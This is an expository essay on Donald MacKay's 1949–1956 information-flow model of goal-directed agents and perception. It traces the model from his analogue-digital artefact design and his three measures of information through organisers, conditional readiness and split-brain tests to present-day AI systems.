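# Donald M. MacKay's information-flow model of goal-directed agents and perception

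## Feedback, information and the artefact of 1949

Donald MacKay's information-flow model is a theory of how any system that pursues goals, whether a brain or a machine, has to handle information. In the model, one part organises action, a higher part sets the goals, and perceiving means keeping the system ready for what its surroundings may require. MacKay (1922–1987), a British physicist who turned to brain research, developed the model between 1949 and 1956, starting from a design for a machine.

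During the Second World War, MacKay worked on radar and on "artificial sense organs" for the directors that aimed naval guns (Husbands and Holland, *The Ratio Club*). He then worked with analogue computers as a doctoral student at King's College London. These represent a quantity by something continuously variable, such as a voltage, while digital computers use separate digits. The press had begun to call digital computers "electronic brains", but MacKay doubted that the brain was a computer of either kind and wanted to know what kind of system it was. In 1949 he became the youngest member of the Ratio Club, a London dining club where neurologists, engineers and mathematicians, including Alan Turing, discussed brains and machines. There he met the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and he spent 1951 in McCulloch's Chicago laboratory on a Rockefeller fellowship. Husbands and Holland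 (2012) write in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* that this year completed his move from information theory to the brain. He later took a chair at Keele University, where he set up a department that combined the study of communication with neuroscience.

### Goals without a mind

MacKay liked to start from the thermostat, as in his November 1952 talk, *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953). Mercury rising in a thermometer reaches a preset level and pushes open a switch, which cuts off an electric heater. When the room cools a little, the mercury drops and the switch closes. If somebody raises the preset level, the heater comes on and warms the room to the new temperature.

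The "goal" of this system is the preset level, and the mismatch between that level and the mercury drives the heater. Engineers call such signals feedback: they come back from the field of action and guide the next step. The same arrangement works for goals that don't involve heat. A mechanism needs receptors that register its distance from the goal and a calculator that works out which step should reduce that distance. If the calculator's output steers the mechanism, it will pursue the goal as far as it can. Guided missiles already used this principle to follow evading targets.

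Still, whoever turns the dial sets the thermostat's target temperature. MacKay complained that "machine" had come to mean a servile thing that might carry out its designer's purposes but, more or less by definition, could form none of its own. He therefore used "artefact", a neutral word for a constructed mechanism, so that the definition would not settle in advance whether such a mechanism could form its own purposes.

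### Three kinds of information

An artefact needs some internal representation of its surroundings to calculate its next step. MacKay described one method that works like the game of twenty questions. The designer fixes a list of yes-or-no questions, and the answers for each fact, written as 1s and 0s, form its code number. Twenty questions can distinguish 2^20 facts, or about a million. Deduction then becomes binary arithmetic, which a calculating machine can do. MacKay thought such a code ideal for exact information of limited variety, and gave chess as an example.

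Sense organs seldom deliver exact information. Suppose a gun-director twice concludes that "the target is to the left", once from a single faint echo and once from a hundred echoes. The code number is the same both times, although only the second case might justify firing. A machine acting on such evidence must therefore represent the weight of evidence for a proposition as well as its form. Husbands and Holland report that MacKay argued, in an introductory talk to the Ratio Club in the autumn of 1949, that no single number could adequately define information.

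MacKay set out the alternative in *Quantal aspects of scientific information* (1953), which separates three senses of "amount of information". Structural information is the number of independent features in a result. Metrical information is the weight of evidence, or precision, behind it. Selective information is the result's unexpectedness. Communication engineers used only this last sense, so MacKay wanted a separate name for it.

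Each of the three had a predecessor, as Anta (2023) shows in *Information, meaning and physics*. The structural measure came from the physicist Dennis Gabor, who divided a signal into minimum units, "logons", each occupying an area Δf·Δt = ½ of frequency and time. On that reckoning one second of a signal with a bandwidth of 4,000 hertz has room for 8,000 logons. The metrical measure came from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who took the information in an observation to be the reciprocal of its variance. If one echo fixes a bearing with a variance of 4 square degrees, it supplies 1/4 of a unit; the mean of a hundred independent echoes has a variance of 0.04 and supplies 25. Selective information is Claude Shannon's measure. For alternatives with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its average value is

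H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits, so that a choice among eight equally likely messages carries three.

A day's temperature chart shows how much the measures can differ. If it holds 24 independent hourly readings, its structural information is 24, and the quality of the thermometer determines its metrical information. But a recipient who already knows it must be one of two equally likely charts gains only one bit of selective information from seeing it, regardless of the number or quality of the readings.

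Structural and metrical information can also be exchanged for each other. MacKay's example was the galvanometer, an instrument for measuring electric current, whose user can gain accuracy by giving up speed. In the simplest case, a hundred independent readings with one unit of metrical information each can be kept as a hundred rough values or averaged in groups of ten to give ten values with ten units each, for the same total.

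MacKay meant the scheme to be very broad. The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who date its conception to 1948, described it as covering both the forming of new representations (science) and the copying of existing ones from one mind to another (communication). Husbands and Holland call Shannon's theory a special case of MacKay's. That seems too strong for the 1953 version, in which unexpectedness is a separate measure that may be unrelated to the other two. According to Anta, Shannon's theory soon eclipsed MacKay's. The distinction between form and weight mattered more for the design of an artefact than the unified theory did.

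### The design

MacKay had applied that distinction in "On the Combination of Digital and Analogue Computing Techniques", a paper on designing what he called analytical engines. Charles Babbage had used that name for the general-purpose calculator he designed in the 1830s. *Donald MacKay*, a publication list from the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics, dates the typescript to 20 May 1949. According to the American Scientific Affiliation's bibliography of his work, it circulated privately for ten years, until MacKay printed it as an appendix to a conference paper. The two techniques in the title correspond to the two aspects of a proposition, since digits suit its form and a continuously variable quantity suits the weight of evidence for it.

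The paper lists twelve functions for the artefact, which fall into a few groups. The artefact must receive information from outside, store it, infer consequences from it, and act on them. If the action does not bring it nearer to its goal, it must try another mode of operation, and it must keep a record of which modes have succeeded. A calculating machine with sense organs and motors attached could do everything up to the action. Trying other modes and recording which ones succeed are the functions that let the artefact's behaviour change with experience.

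They also bear on where purposes come from. The designer need only build in one principle, such as seeking stability, because the artefact can develop subsidiary purposes that serve it. Suppose that a conflict between two stored statements counts as a disturbance, and that asking a certain person a question has usually removed such conflicts. This record of success will make the artefact more likely to ask that person again, and it will come to seek out conversation, although no one wrote conversation into the design. What people tell it becomes part of its history and shapes its later purposes. Two artefacts of the same design could therefore end up pursuing different things, and the designer could not work out those purposes from the blueprint. The first principle remains the designer's, so the case for the artefact having purposes of its own rests on the subsidiary ones.

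In his 1952 talk, MacKay illustrated how a record of success can shape behaviour. He imagined a typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word, and a mechanism that punches the keys at random. At first it produces a jumble. The designer then makes the chance of each word depend on the words before it, much as one loads a die, so that after "eaten my" the names of foods become more likely. Setting all those weights by hand would take an enormous amount of work, so MacKay proposed that the machine acquire them through training. A person sits beside it, as one would with a child, and signals whether its latest words make sense. These signals raise the chances of sequences that succeed and lower the chances of the rest. In principle, the machine could extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text. MacKay compared the process to natural selection.

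### What noise is for

The design needs a physical way to produce weighted probabilities, and it uses noise, which engineers normally try to remove. An element fires if its input reaches a threshold S₀ and otherwise stays silent. The input is a signal of strength S plus random noise of typical size N. A signal just below the threshold would have no effect on its own, but the noise sometimes raises the input enough for the element to fire.

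A worked example makes the size of the effect plain. The figures are illustrative and not MacKay's, and they rest on the assumption that the noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation N. The chance of firing is then

P = Φ((S − S₀)/N)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With S = 0.8, S₀ = 1 and N = 0.2, the signal is one standard deviation short of the threshold, and the element fires about 16% of the time. If the threshold falls to 0.6, the same signal is one standard deviation above it, and the chance rises to about 84%. The lower threshold has a price. With no signal present, the chance of a false firing goes from about 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 740.

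The element's output is digital, but its probability of firing is continuous. At the original threshold, a signal of 0.7 makes it fire about 7% of the time and a signal of 0.9 about 31%, so over many trials the frequency of firing reflects the strength of the evidence. Adjusting a threshold can also record success, since it makes a given response more or less likely the next time.

MacKay sorted the possible behaviours by two ratios, S/S₀ and N/S₀. These are enough because P depends only on (S/S₀ − 1)/(N/S₀), as dividing the formula through by S₀ shows. In the table, "high" and "low" mean 1.5 and 0.5 for the signal, and 1 and 0.1 for the noise.

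| S/S₀ | N/S₀ | Fires with signal | Fires without signal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Almost always | Almost never | Reliable and repeatable, like an ordinary digital computer |
| High | High | 69% | 16% | Follows the evidence on the whole, with lapses and unprompted departures |
| Low | Low | Almost never | Almost never | Inert; the evidence has no effect |
| Low | High | 31% | 16% | Largely random, with a slight bias towards the evidence |

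MacKay proposed testing for indeterminacy by giving two identical artefacts identical information and seeing whether they always act alike. Artefacts made entirely of elements in the first row would always act alike, and so fail the test. With noise, they would soon differ. Two copies of an element that fires 16% of the time agree on about 73% of occasions, and the chance that they agree ten times running is less than one in twenty.

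Noise also gives the artefact something new to try when its present mode of operation fails. In 1952, members of the Macy conferences, the American meetings on cybernetics, objected to a similar reliance on randomness by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Jerome Wiesner pointed out that anyone looking for a card in a shuffled pack does no better by drawing at random than by going through the pack in order, and may do worse by looking at some cards twice. (For a pack of 52, the averages are 26.5 looks in order and 52 at random, if each card goes back after a look.) Husbands and Holland report that Ashby later decided he had misplaced his emphasis on randomness. The objection counts against noise as a method of search, at least where the artefact can list its options and keep track of those it has tried. It does not apply to the other use of noise, which is to turn the weight of evidence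 into a probability of acting.

In Chicago, MacKay and McCulloch took up the separate question of whether nerve cells mix the digital and the analogue. A nerve impulse is all-or-none, which had encouraged the comparison with binary digits. They calculated how much information a typical synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, could convey if only the presence or absence of an impulse counted, and how much if the intervals between impulses counted too. The intervals, which vary continuously, were the more efficient code under conditions like those of the nervous system. This result concerned capacity and could not establish which code the brain uses. MacKay and McCulloch thought it more likely that several properties of the impulse carry information at once, and Husbands and Holland say that later findings supported them.

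MacKay later admitted that the artefact of 1949 could think only in its designer's vocabulary, a limit that neither noise nor a record of success could remove. For example, experience can change the odds of every sequence of the typewriter's 5,000 words, but it cannot add another key. Similarly, an artefact that codes facts by a fixed list of questions cannot register a difference that none of the questions covers. In 1952 MacKay was still confident that an engineer could remedy any shortcoming in an artefact's behaviour as soon as somebody could specify it. But unless the artefact can form concepts for itself, a person has to notice what is missing and build it in.

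## The model of 1951–1956: organising action and matching the world

An engineer can make a logical machine less rigid by adding some chance to it. MacKay wrote about this in 1949, as did Turing in 1950. In his 1952 talk MacKay proposed starting instead with an artefact that acts more or less at random and letting success and failure bring order to what it does. The order then comes from the artefact's own history, and the designer does not have to settle in advance every distinction it can make.

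The word-printing machine illustrated this approach. If the odds of each word depend on the two words before it, a machine with a vocabulary of 5,000 words has to learn 5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 weights, or 125 billion. MacKay thought it would be much simpler to work with a small set of basic symbols instead of words. With thirty symbols, the same scheme needs only 27,000 weights. But two letters are a much poorer guide than two words to what comes next, so the advantage depends on whether the machine can build up longer units and handle each as one piece.

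A sentence can also make sense but have nothing to do with what is going on. MacKay therefore wanted to connect the machine to an outside field of activity, so that signals from that field could change the probabilities too and make the machine's output relevant.

### One turn of the cycle

MacKay took these ideas to a congress of psychologists in Montréal in June 1954. According to the American Scientific Affiliation's bibliography, the abstract of his talk was titled "Supralogical Behaviour in Automata", and he revised the talk for the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1956 as "Towards an Information-Flow Model of Human Behaviour". In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) cited his papers of the 1950s and summarised the model in its simplest form, which has two levels. The organising system selects and deploys courses of action under feedback from the senses. A supervisory level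 above it, which MacKay elsewhere called the metaorganising system, chooses the goals and decides which matters more when they conflict.

The model has the same cycle as a thermostat. Signals from the field of action show how far the system is from its goal. The organising system then selects an action likely to bring the system closer to that goal, and the action changes the field, which produces new signals.

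A thermostat can do only two things, whereas an agent with a large repertoire has a harder choice to make. Its record of success makes that choice easier. The supervisory level takes over from the person who sets the thermostat's dial, and can change the goal while the organising system goes on working as before.

MacKay derived this skeleton from the minimum requirements for intelligent, purposeful behaviour in an organism or automaton, and hoped it would help researchers interpret clinical findings. Damage to small structures deep in the brain can leave a patient unconscious even though the rest of the brain can still organise complex movements under sensory control. Surgeons can remove large areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, without causing unconsciousness, although the patient loses particular sensory or motor functions. MacKay suggested that conscious experience depends on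 the part of the system that supervises and evaluates itself. These cases fit an organising system that can run without its supervisor. They are weaker evidence that the deep structures set goals, because damage there might cause unconsciousness for another reason, such as a failure to keep the cortex awake.

### Readiness for what may happen

An agent that only corrected errors after they appeared would often act too late, so it also has to prepare for things that have not happened yet. MacKay called this preparation conditional readiness. It consists of the agent's current probabilities of acting in each way if given circumstances arise, written P(r | c) for each response r in each set of circumstances c.

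His example was a familiar face. Seeing it may call for no movement, only a readiness to react to that person, perhaps by waving if he looks up or using his name if he comes over. The agent's "world" is implicit in such probabilities. Somebody who knows that the cellar stairs have a step missing only needs to be ready to reach further with a foot at the right moment, and doesn't need to picture the staircase on the way down.

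A brain could hold these probabilities without listing them anywhere. MacKay described a nerve cell's chance of firing as varying continuously with the timing and layout of hundreds or even thousands of incoming signals. To specify the state of a group of cells fully, one therefore has to know both which cells are firing now and what the cells would do under other conditions, for example how likely C is to happen if A happens but B does not. Cells that are silent at the moment also contribute to this matrix of probabilities, which grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination needs its own set of probabilities.

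MacKay had already defined meaning in terms of probabilities of response in *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, a talk he gave in November 1950. The meaning of an incoming signal for the artefact is the spectrum of probabilities over the artefact's possible responses.

A signal's meaning differs from the amount of selective information it supplies. Suppose an artefact has four possible responses, all equally likely, so that its uncertainty is 2 bits. A signal raises the probability of the first response to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each. The uncertainty falls to 1.36 bits, so the signal has supplied 0.64 bits. A signal that raised the second response to 70% instead would supply the same amount. But if the first response is to stop and the second is to go on, the two signals have opposite meanings for the artefact.

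### How organisers form

To act on a readiness such as "if there is a chair", an agent must be able to tell a chair from other things. In the 1949 design, that ability depended on distinctions the designer had supplied. MacKay instead let the agent's own acts serve as its vocabulary.

Suppose a blindfolded man runs a finger round a wooden triangle. He needs only two kinds of act, moving straight and turning. Three straight strokes, with turns that add up to 360 degrees, return the finger to its starting point and original direction. A larger triangle of the same shape needs longer strokes but the same turns, and rotating the triangle changes only his starting direction. The form of the routine stays the same, so it can stand for "triangle" even if nobody has taught him the word. MacKay's general principle was that an artefact that always balances a certain pattern with the same kind of response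 can, by that fact alone, name the pattern in all its transformations.

In MacKay's model, when a pattern of demand recurs, the organising system tries out sequences of elementary acts, and feedback makes the successful ones more probable. Over time, a sequence that copes with the pattern becomes an internal routine, which he called an organiser. The organiser becomes active when that pattern occurs and seldom otherwise, so it can serve as an internal symbol for the pattern.

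Trial and error would be far too slow if the agent had to find a whole routine at once. With ten alternatives at each of six steps, random trials would take a million attempts on average. But if the mismatch shrinks whenever one act is right, the agent can keep that act and work on the next. It then needs about ten attempts per step, or sixty altogether. This weakens Wiesner's objection about the shuffled pack, where a wrong card gives no clue to the position of the right one. The objection still holds for a problem like a combination lock, which gives no sign of progress until every digit is correct.

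MacKay also used organisers to distinguish reception from perception. An agent's receptors can take in signals, much as a camera receives light, without the agent perceiving anything. Perception requires a matching response, in which the organising system's internal activity adapts to the incoming signals until it balances them. In 1950 MacKay contrasted reception with "recognition", and he allowed the response to consist entirely of a change in the artefact's internal representation of what is the case.

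For MacKay, the matching response is perceiving, and no later stage has to inspect its result. He remarked in 1952 that it is the person who falls in love, not the nerve cells. By the same reasoning, the person sees a chair, while the matching goes on in the person's organising system.

An organiser is the agent's own activity, so it can also start without incoming signals. On this account, the agent recognises something when signals evoke the routine and remembers it when the same routine becomes active again from within, so memory does not need a separate store of pictures.

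MacKay applied these ideas to machines in "The Epistemological Problem for Automata", his chapter in *Automata Studies* (1956), a collection that Shannon edited with the mathematician John McCarthy. The problem is how an automaton could come to know something that its designer gave it no symbol for. If organisers can form by trial and error and then act as symbols, the automaton can supply the missing symbol itself.

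An agent can also apply this process to its own results. As early as 1950 MacKay suggested that an artefact could generate new hypotheses by abstracting from its own activity of abstraction. For instance, an agent with separate routines for triangles, squares and pentagons might acquire the concept of a polygon by developing a further routine for what they share, a series of strokes and turns that ends where it began.

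### A chair in the wrong place

Suppose a woman comes home at night and finds that the hall light has failed. She crosses her living room to switch on a lamp, but somebody has moved a chair into her path.

Her supervisory level has set the goal of reaching the lamp and put it ahead of taking off her coat. Her organising system has a routine for crossing this room, built up over hundreds of earlier crossings, so she walks at almost her usual speed. The carpet and the edge of the table feel as they should, and her organising system matches these signals so easily that she hardly notices them. She isn't thinking about the chair, but her conditional readiness includes its usual place, so she would turn towards the window if she wanted to sit down.

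Something brushes her coat, but the contact is too slight to pass her threshold of evidence, the amount she needs before she draws a conclusion or acts, so she keeps walking. Then her shin hits something hard. Nothing in her routine for crossing the room matches this signal, so she stops and draws back. That response is enough for her to perceive an obstacle, but not yet a chair.

A woman who has walked into something reaches down to feel it. Her hand finds an edge, a corner and then an upright, and each contact changes which movement she is likely to make next. After a second or two, her movements settle into her routine for handling chairs. She recognises that she has walked into a chair, and although it still blocks her way, her organising system now has a match for it.

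Her readiness has changed for much more than the next step. The figures below are illustrative.

| If… | she will probably… | Before the collision | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| she is heading for the lamp | walk straight on | 99% | 2% |
| she wants to sit down | turn towards the window | 95% | 5% |
| a visitor follows her in | warn him about a chair | 1% | 90% |
| the telephone rings in the hall | go back the way she came | 95% | 95% |

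The one fact she has learned is a change across many rows at once, most of which will never be used. She steps round the chair and turns on the lamp. The supervisory level may now set a new goal, such as putting the chair back. If she thinks of the chair later, in bed, the same organiser is active again, even though there is no chair there to touch.

### Something new

The woman can perceive the chair because she already has a routine for chairs. If perceiving is matching, it is harder to explain how anyone could perceive something they have no match for. MacKay held that an artefact could discover new invariants through a self-guiding statistical process. If the obstacle were a harp, and the woman had never come across one, her hand could still follow a curve, press a string and feel it give. She would perceive something curved and stringed well before she had a single routine for the whole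 harp, and repeated encounters could join the routines for its parts into one.

That accounts for new combinations of familiar parts, but not for a feature to which none of the agent's elementary acts responds. An artefact that can only push and turn may arrive at the concept of a triangle, but no sequence of pushes and turns will give it the concept of red. The designer still chooses the elementary acts, just as the designer of the word-printing machine chooses its keys. MacKay's designer supplies the acts that compose concepts instead of the finished concepts. This greatly widens the range of possible concepts, since ten elementary acts allow a million different routines of six acts each, but the choice of acts still limits that range. Human beings may be limited in the same way. They cannot sense radio waves, and formed the concept with the help of theory and of instruments that turn the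 waves into something they can see or hear.

The agent's goals also limit its concepts, because it keeps the routines that succeed. A robot vacuum cleaner that only has to go round things needs only one organiser for chairs, boxes and sleeping dogs, so it would never learn from feedback to tell them apart.

### Is readiness a representation?

A thermostat is set to turn on the heating if the room cools, but few people would say that it represents the winter. This raises the question of why a larger set of such tendencies should represent the world.

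MacKay later compared the brain with a slide rule, which has a multiplication table built into its structure rather than written out. Each number on its scales is placed at a distance proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along the other, which adds log 2 to log 3, and reads off 6. MacKay thought that much of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge might likewise be implicit in the structure of the brain.

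The comparison shows how information can be present without anybody having written it out. But a slide rule represents products to the person who reads it, and the brain has no such reader inside it. In the model, use and correction take the place of a reader. The woman's organising system relied on her readiness to guide her steps, the readiness was wrong about the chair, and the collision led to a change in it. A slide rule with a misprinted scale, by contrast, keeps giving the same wrong answer. On this view, a readiness represents the world because it can be wrong about the world and the agent can correct it. A thermostat that learned from its mistakes would then also represent the world to a small degree, which seems acceptable.

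Desires complicate this account. A burglar and the owner of a house may believe exactly the same things about the living room but be ready to do very different things in it. If their readiness is their picture of the room, they seem to have different pictures. The model's two levels help with this problem, because readiness can depend on the current goal, among other circumstances. If both had the goal of sitting down, they would go to the same chair.

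People also notice differences that don't affect anything they do, such as one between two shades of grey on a stranger's wall. MacKay could count noticing them as an internal response, since he had allowed for changes in the agent's representation of what is the case. But that adds an explicit representation to the readiness and makes the theory harder to test. If any internal change counts as a response, no perception could be evidence against the claim that perceiving is responding. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to specify in advance which internal activity does the matching, then check whether perception changes when that activity does.

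## The model as a design for artificial agents

In 1958 MacKay presented the model at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Engineers could already build machines that calculated faster than any person, and his paper, "Operational Aspects of Intellect", dealt with what else an artificial agent would need. It was published in 1959, and the American Scientific Affiliation lists it as having the 1949 design as its appendix.

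### Beyond calculation

As in the design of 1949, MacKay wanted physical variables for the weight of evidence, separate from the symbols that stand for the propositions. The agent also needs a threshold of evidence, which he thought should suit the importance of the decision. Elementary decision theory gives one way of setting it. If acting on a true conclusion gains B and acting on a false one costs C, an agent that gives the conclusion probability p should act when pB exceeds (1 − p)C, that is, when

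p > C/(B + C)

A gun-director loses little by turning the gun towards an empty patch of sky, so B and C may be equal, and any probability above 50% is enough. Firing at nothing gives away the ship's position. If that harm is 19 times the benefit of a hit, the threshold for firing rises to 95%. Suppose the director starts with even odds and each echo doubles them. It will then turn the gun after one echo and fire after five.

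MacKay thought an artificial agent needed a sense of getting closer to a solution. Without it, the agent can't tell whether to continue a line of thought or drop it. People working on a proof often have this sense, even though they can't measure their distance from the goal as a thermostat does with a thermometer. Shannon had proposed something similar for chess in 1950, a score for each position that estimates the player's prospects.

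The agent must also ignore most of its alternatives. In chess, with 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 sequences. If only five moves a turn seem worth considering, 625 sequences are left, but the best move may be among the 25 that the agent ignored.

Unequal weights help here because they reduce the information needed to make a decision, as MacKay measures it. The calculation is the same as for the artefact with four responses. Choosing among four equally likely conclusions takes 2 bits, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 reduce this to about 1.36 bits, the same as choosing among about 2.6 equally likely conclusions.

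The agent could settle the rest at random, using the weights as the odds. If the weights are accurate, it will then be right 52% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. But it would be right 70% of the time if it always picked the most likely conclusion, so randomness makes a single decision less accurate. Randomness is more useful when the agent can try again, or when its weights may be wrong, because it then sometimes picks the other three conclusions.

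### Two routes from the station

MacKay concluded that an artificial agent should be part digital and part analogue. Take a traveller who can walk home from the station by either of two routes. Which route to take is a yes-or-no matter and suits a digital switch. How far the traveller leans towards one of them is a matter of degree, and a voltage can represent it. Let V be the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the left-hand route, so that the chance of taking that route is

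P = 1/(1 + e^(−V))

At V = 0 the chances are even. A memory of roadworks on the left contributes −1, and P falls to 27%. A neighbour's remark that the roadworks have finished contributes +2, which brings V to +1 and P to 73%. Independent pieces of evidence combine by addition, and voltages can add without any calculation. At the junction, noise and a threshold turn V into a choice, as in the 1949 design.

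MacKay granted that a digital machine can store V as a number, do the additions and draw a random number at the end, but he thought this inefficient. The work grows with the amount of evidence. A machine that does a thousand multiplications a second needs one second to weigh a thousand signals once, whereas a thousand currents that meet in a wire add up immediately.

The argument from economy has fared badly. A single AI chip now performs about a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second, and large language models run on thousands of such chips. These models compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and usually pick one using a random number. Their graded weights and controlled randomness are both implemented digitally.

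Digital systems also make discoveries. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch system. A language model writes variations on earlier programs, a separate program scores their output, and the best scorers become starting points for further variations. One of the resulting programs built an eight-dimensional "cap set", a collection of grid points with no three in a line, that had 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest previously known.

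MacKay's claim about function, that an agent needs graded weights and some disciplined randomness, still looks right on this evidence. FunSearch scores each attempt and relies partly on chance to vary the next. His claim about hardware looks wrong as a guide to what engineers should build, at least while digital chips are cheap. Part of it may still hold where energy is the main concern, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and one of these chips uses several hundred or more.

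By 1985 MacKay had a stronger argument, which did not depend on cost. When a mechanism reaches a branch point, it can consult a rule, as a digital computer does, or perform a physical experiment, as a slide rule and the nervous system do. A rule may select the experiment, but the outcome depends on the physical world, and no finite set of rules is completely equivalent to such an experiment. MacKay argued that a machine combining both methods could escape the limits of pure symbol manipulation.

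The difference is real, but it isn't a difference between digital and analogue machines. A digital computer also appeals to the world if it has a camera or takes its random numbers from electrical noise. The lack of complete equivalence also matters little in practice. A slide rule is accurate to about three figures, and a program can easily do better. A program can't predict which way a particular burst of noise will push a decision, but it can match the odds as closely as anyone likes, and an agent's long-run behaviour depends on those odds.

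### Choosing between goals

FunSearch looked for larger cap sets because its researchers had chosen that problem and written the program that scored the attempts. In MacKay's model, the supervisory level sets goals and the organising system finds ways to reach them, so the researchers did the supervisory level's work.

The supervisory level chooses goals and ranks them when they conflict. In 1985 MacKay added an optional task, in which this level also forms a picture of itself and evaluates how it makes judgments.

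A delivery robot illustrates the difference. It has to deliver parcels and keep its battery charged, and its supervisory level sends it to charge first whenever the battery falls below 20%. After running flat three times in cold weather, it raises the threshold to 30%, which only revises a priority. It would be evaluating its own evaluation if it then found that it had been judging its priorities only by how often it ran flat, and started counting late parcels too.

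MacKay avoided an endless series of supervisors, each watching the one before, by letting the supervisory level include itself among the things it represents. Self-inspection can still miss errors, however. If the robot's clock is slow and its records therefore never list a parcel as late, the robot may go on approving of its own judgement.

MacKay thought such a system would show many of the signs people take as evidence of self-consciousness. He suspected that human consciousness depends on a system of this kind, but he did not conclude that such a system must be conscious.

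### Can the supervisor be divided?

If that is right, two supervisory levels in one head might mean two conscious agents. This question arose with split-brain patients. To relieve their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. When experimenters gave the two hemispheres different instructions, the hemispheres could conflict, and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry described such patients as having two free wills. MacKay thought the evidence showed only that each half could pursue its own goal and that these goals could clash. Both halves might still be under a single supervisory level.

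In 1982 Donald and Valerie MacKay reported a test of this on one patient. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Split-Brain*. The experimenters flashed a digit in the left half of the patient's visual field, which sends its signals to the right hemisphere. Speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so the patient could not simply name the digit. He guessed aloud, and his left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed up for a higher number or down for a lower one until he reached the right answer. With ten digits, a player who always guesses near the middle of those remaining needs at most four guesses.

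The two halves could therefore exchange information and instructions. The MacKays saw no sign of the second source of supervisory initiative they would have expected if the patient had two wills.

The game is weak evidence for a single supervisor. It looks quite like a conversation between two agents, though de Haan and colleagues point out that it might involve only one, who knew the digit all along and needed the guessing to find the word for it. The game also gives both halves the same aim, to get the right answer. Two supervisors would therefore have no reason to conflict, so the lack of conflict can't show that there was only one. Evidence for a single supervisor has to come from cases where the two halves have reason to rank goals differently.

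Later experiments give MacKay's view some support. One patient in the review matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and put names to them better when they appeared on the right, whether the answer came by speech, left hand or right hand. *Visual integration across fixation* describes another patient, DDC, whose automatic processing was split but who appeared unified when the task forced a deliberate approach. *Hemispheric disparity theory* likewise treats the higher control networks on the two sides as acting unsplit. If these findings hold generally, the division may lie lower than MacKay placed it, in perception more than in the pursuit of goals.

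They still leave open what produces the unity. The operation spares many connections deep in the brain, where MacKay looked for the supervisory level, and these may keep the two sides unified. But one hemisphere may also pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, as two cooperating agents might. De Haan and colleagues report a consensus that the evidence does not yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two.

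### Tests for a mind

In his 1952 talk, MacKay argued that if anyone can say exactly what behaviour would show a mind, an artefact can in principle produce that behaviour. His reason was that an exact description of a behavioural test also specifies a mechanism that can meet it.

This claim is too strong as stated. Deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop is an exactly specified test, and Turing proved in 1936 that no computing machine can pass it. MacKay could reply that people can't pass it either, and limit the claim to tests that people do pass. For a finite test of that kind, the proof is trivial, because the machine can try every possible answer until one meets the specification. But a page of 2,000 characters drawn from thirty symbols has about 10^2954 possible versions, too many to try. The hard part is reaching a good answer in a reasonable time, which the weights,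 thresholds and sense of progress in the 1958 paper were meant to address.

The mathematician Martyn Cundy told MacKay that the claim was self-evident. Cundy wrote that anyone can imagine a machine that does what they have decided in advance it should do, and that it would be simpler to record a person's whole life and play it back. MacKay answered that behaviour includes dialogue, and a recording would respond to a new question with an old reply to a different one. This rebuts the point about the recording, but Cundy's first objection has some force, because meeting a specification is a smaller achievement than knowing what to specify. MacKay conceded this, and said it was "Not proven" whether people could ever understand themselves well enough to specify a full human personality.

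Oliver Barclay, another respondent, objected that the artefact's randomness showed only freedom from logical constraint, which is the negative side of free will. MacKay agreed that no observation could compel anybody to credit the artefact with free will, but said that the same holds for other people. (He argued separately that a free choice is logically indeterminate for the person making it, even if the brain is a mechanism.)

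Gordon Barnes imagined a series of machines running from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat and finally a cork bobbing on water. He suggested that either the cork has a mind too or MacKay must say where in the series minds begin. MacKay replied that one can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing how many hairs make a beard. This is a good answer to the demand for an exact point, but it doesn't help with the more basic question of what the artefact has more of than the cork. MacKay needed his account of goals and self-evaluation to answer that.

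The claim also drew responses in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, where MacKay had published his 1950 talk on mind-like behaviour. The physiologist Pirenne (1952) published *Mind-Like Behaviour in Artefacts and the Concept of Mind* in February, and the philosopher Mays (1952) published a note under the same title in August. MacKay published a reply to Mays in 1953.

Mays set out his general position in *Can Machines Think*, an article from the same period directed at Turing. He held that people reserve the word "thinking" for beings that also sense, feel and will, and that a machine has no private experience. He used an example from Locke and Descartes to claim that even a parrot that argued like a man would not persuade us that it thought.

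MacKay did not regard good argument as proof of a mind either, but he disagreed with this position about what else could settle the matter. When Barnes doubted that anyone could believe in a personality made of valves and wires, MacKay asked why the material should be relevant. He also warned that anyone who set a strict test for consciousness might fail it in other people's eyes. The parrot example shows that fluent speech is not enough, but not that only human beings can have whatever else a mind requires.

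### Playing a part

In 1985 MacKay argued against taking conversation with a machine as proof that a person is there. His example was Bill Bloggs, a secret agent who hates classical music and has a family, but who under cover is Joe, a bachelor who loves the classics. Joe can chat without a script and may fool everyone he meets, but he and Bloggs are still one person. MacKay argued that a program that plays a part entirely by rule gives no better grounds for believing in an extra person. He compared a satisfying exchange of messages with a machine to a child's meeting with Santa Claus in a toy shop.

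The comparison leaves out Bloggs, the person behind Joe. Joe isn't an extra person; Bloggs does the thinking for both. If a machine plays Joe, one can still ask whether anyone fills Bloggs's role. The programmers are a plausible answer if they wrote every rule. They are a less plausible answer if the machine learned its odds from examples, as MacKay had proposed in 1952.

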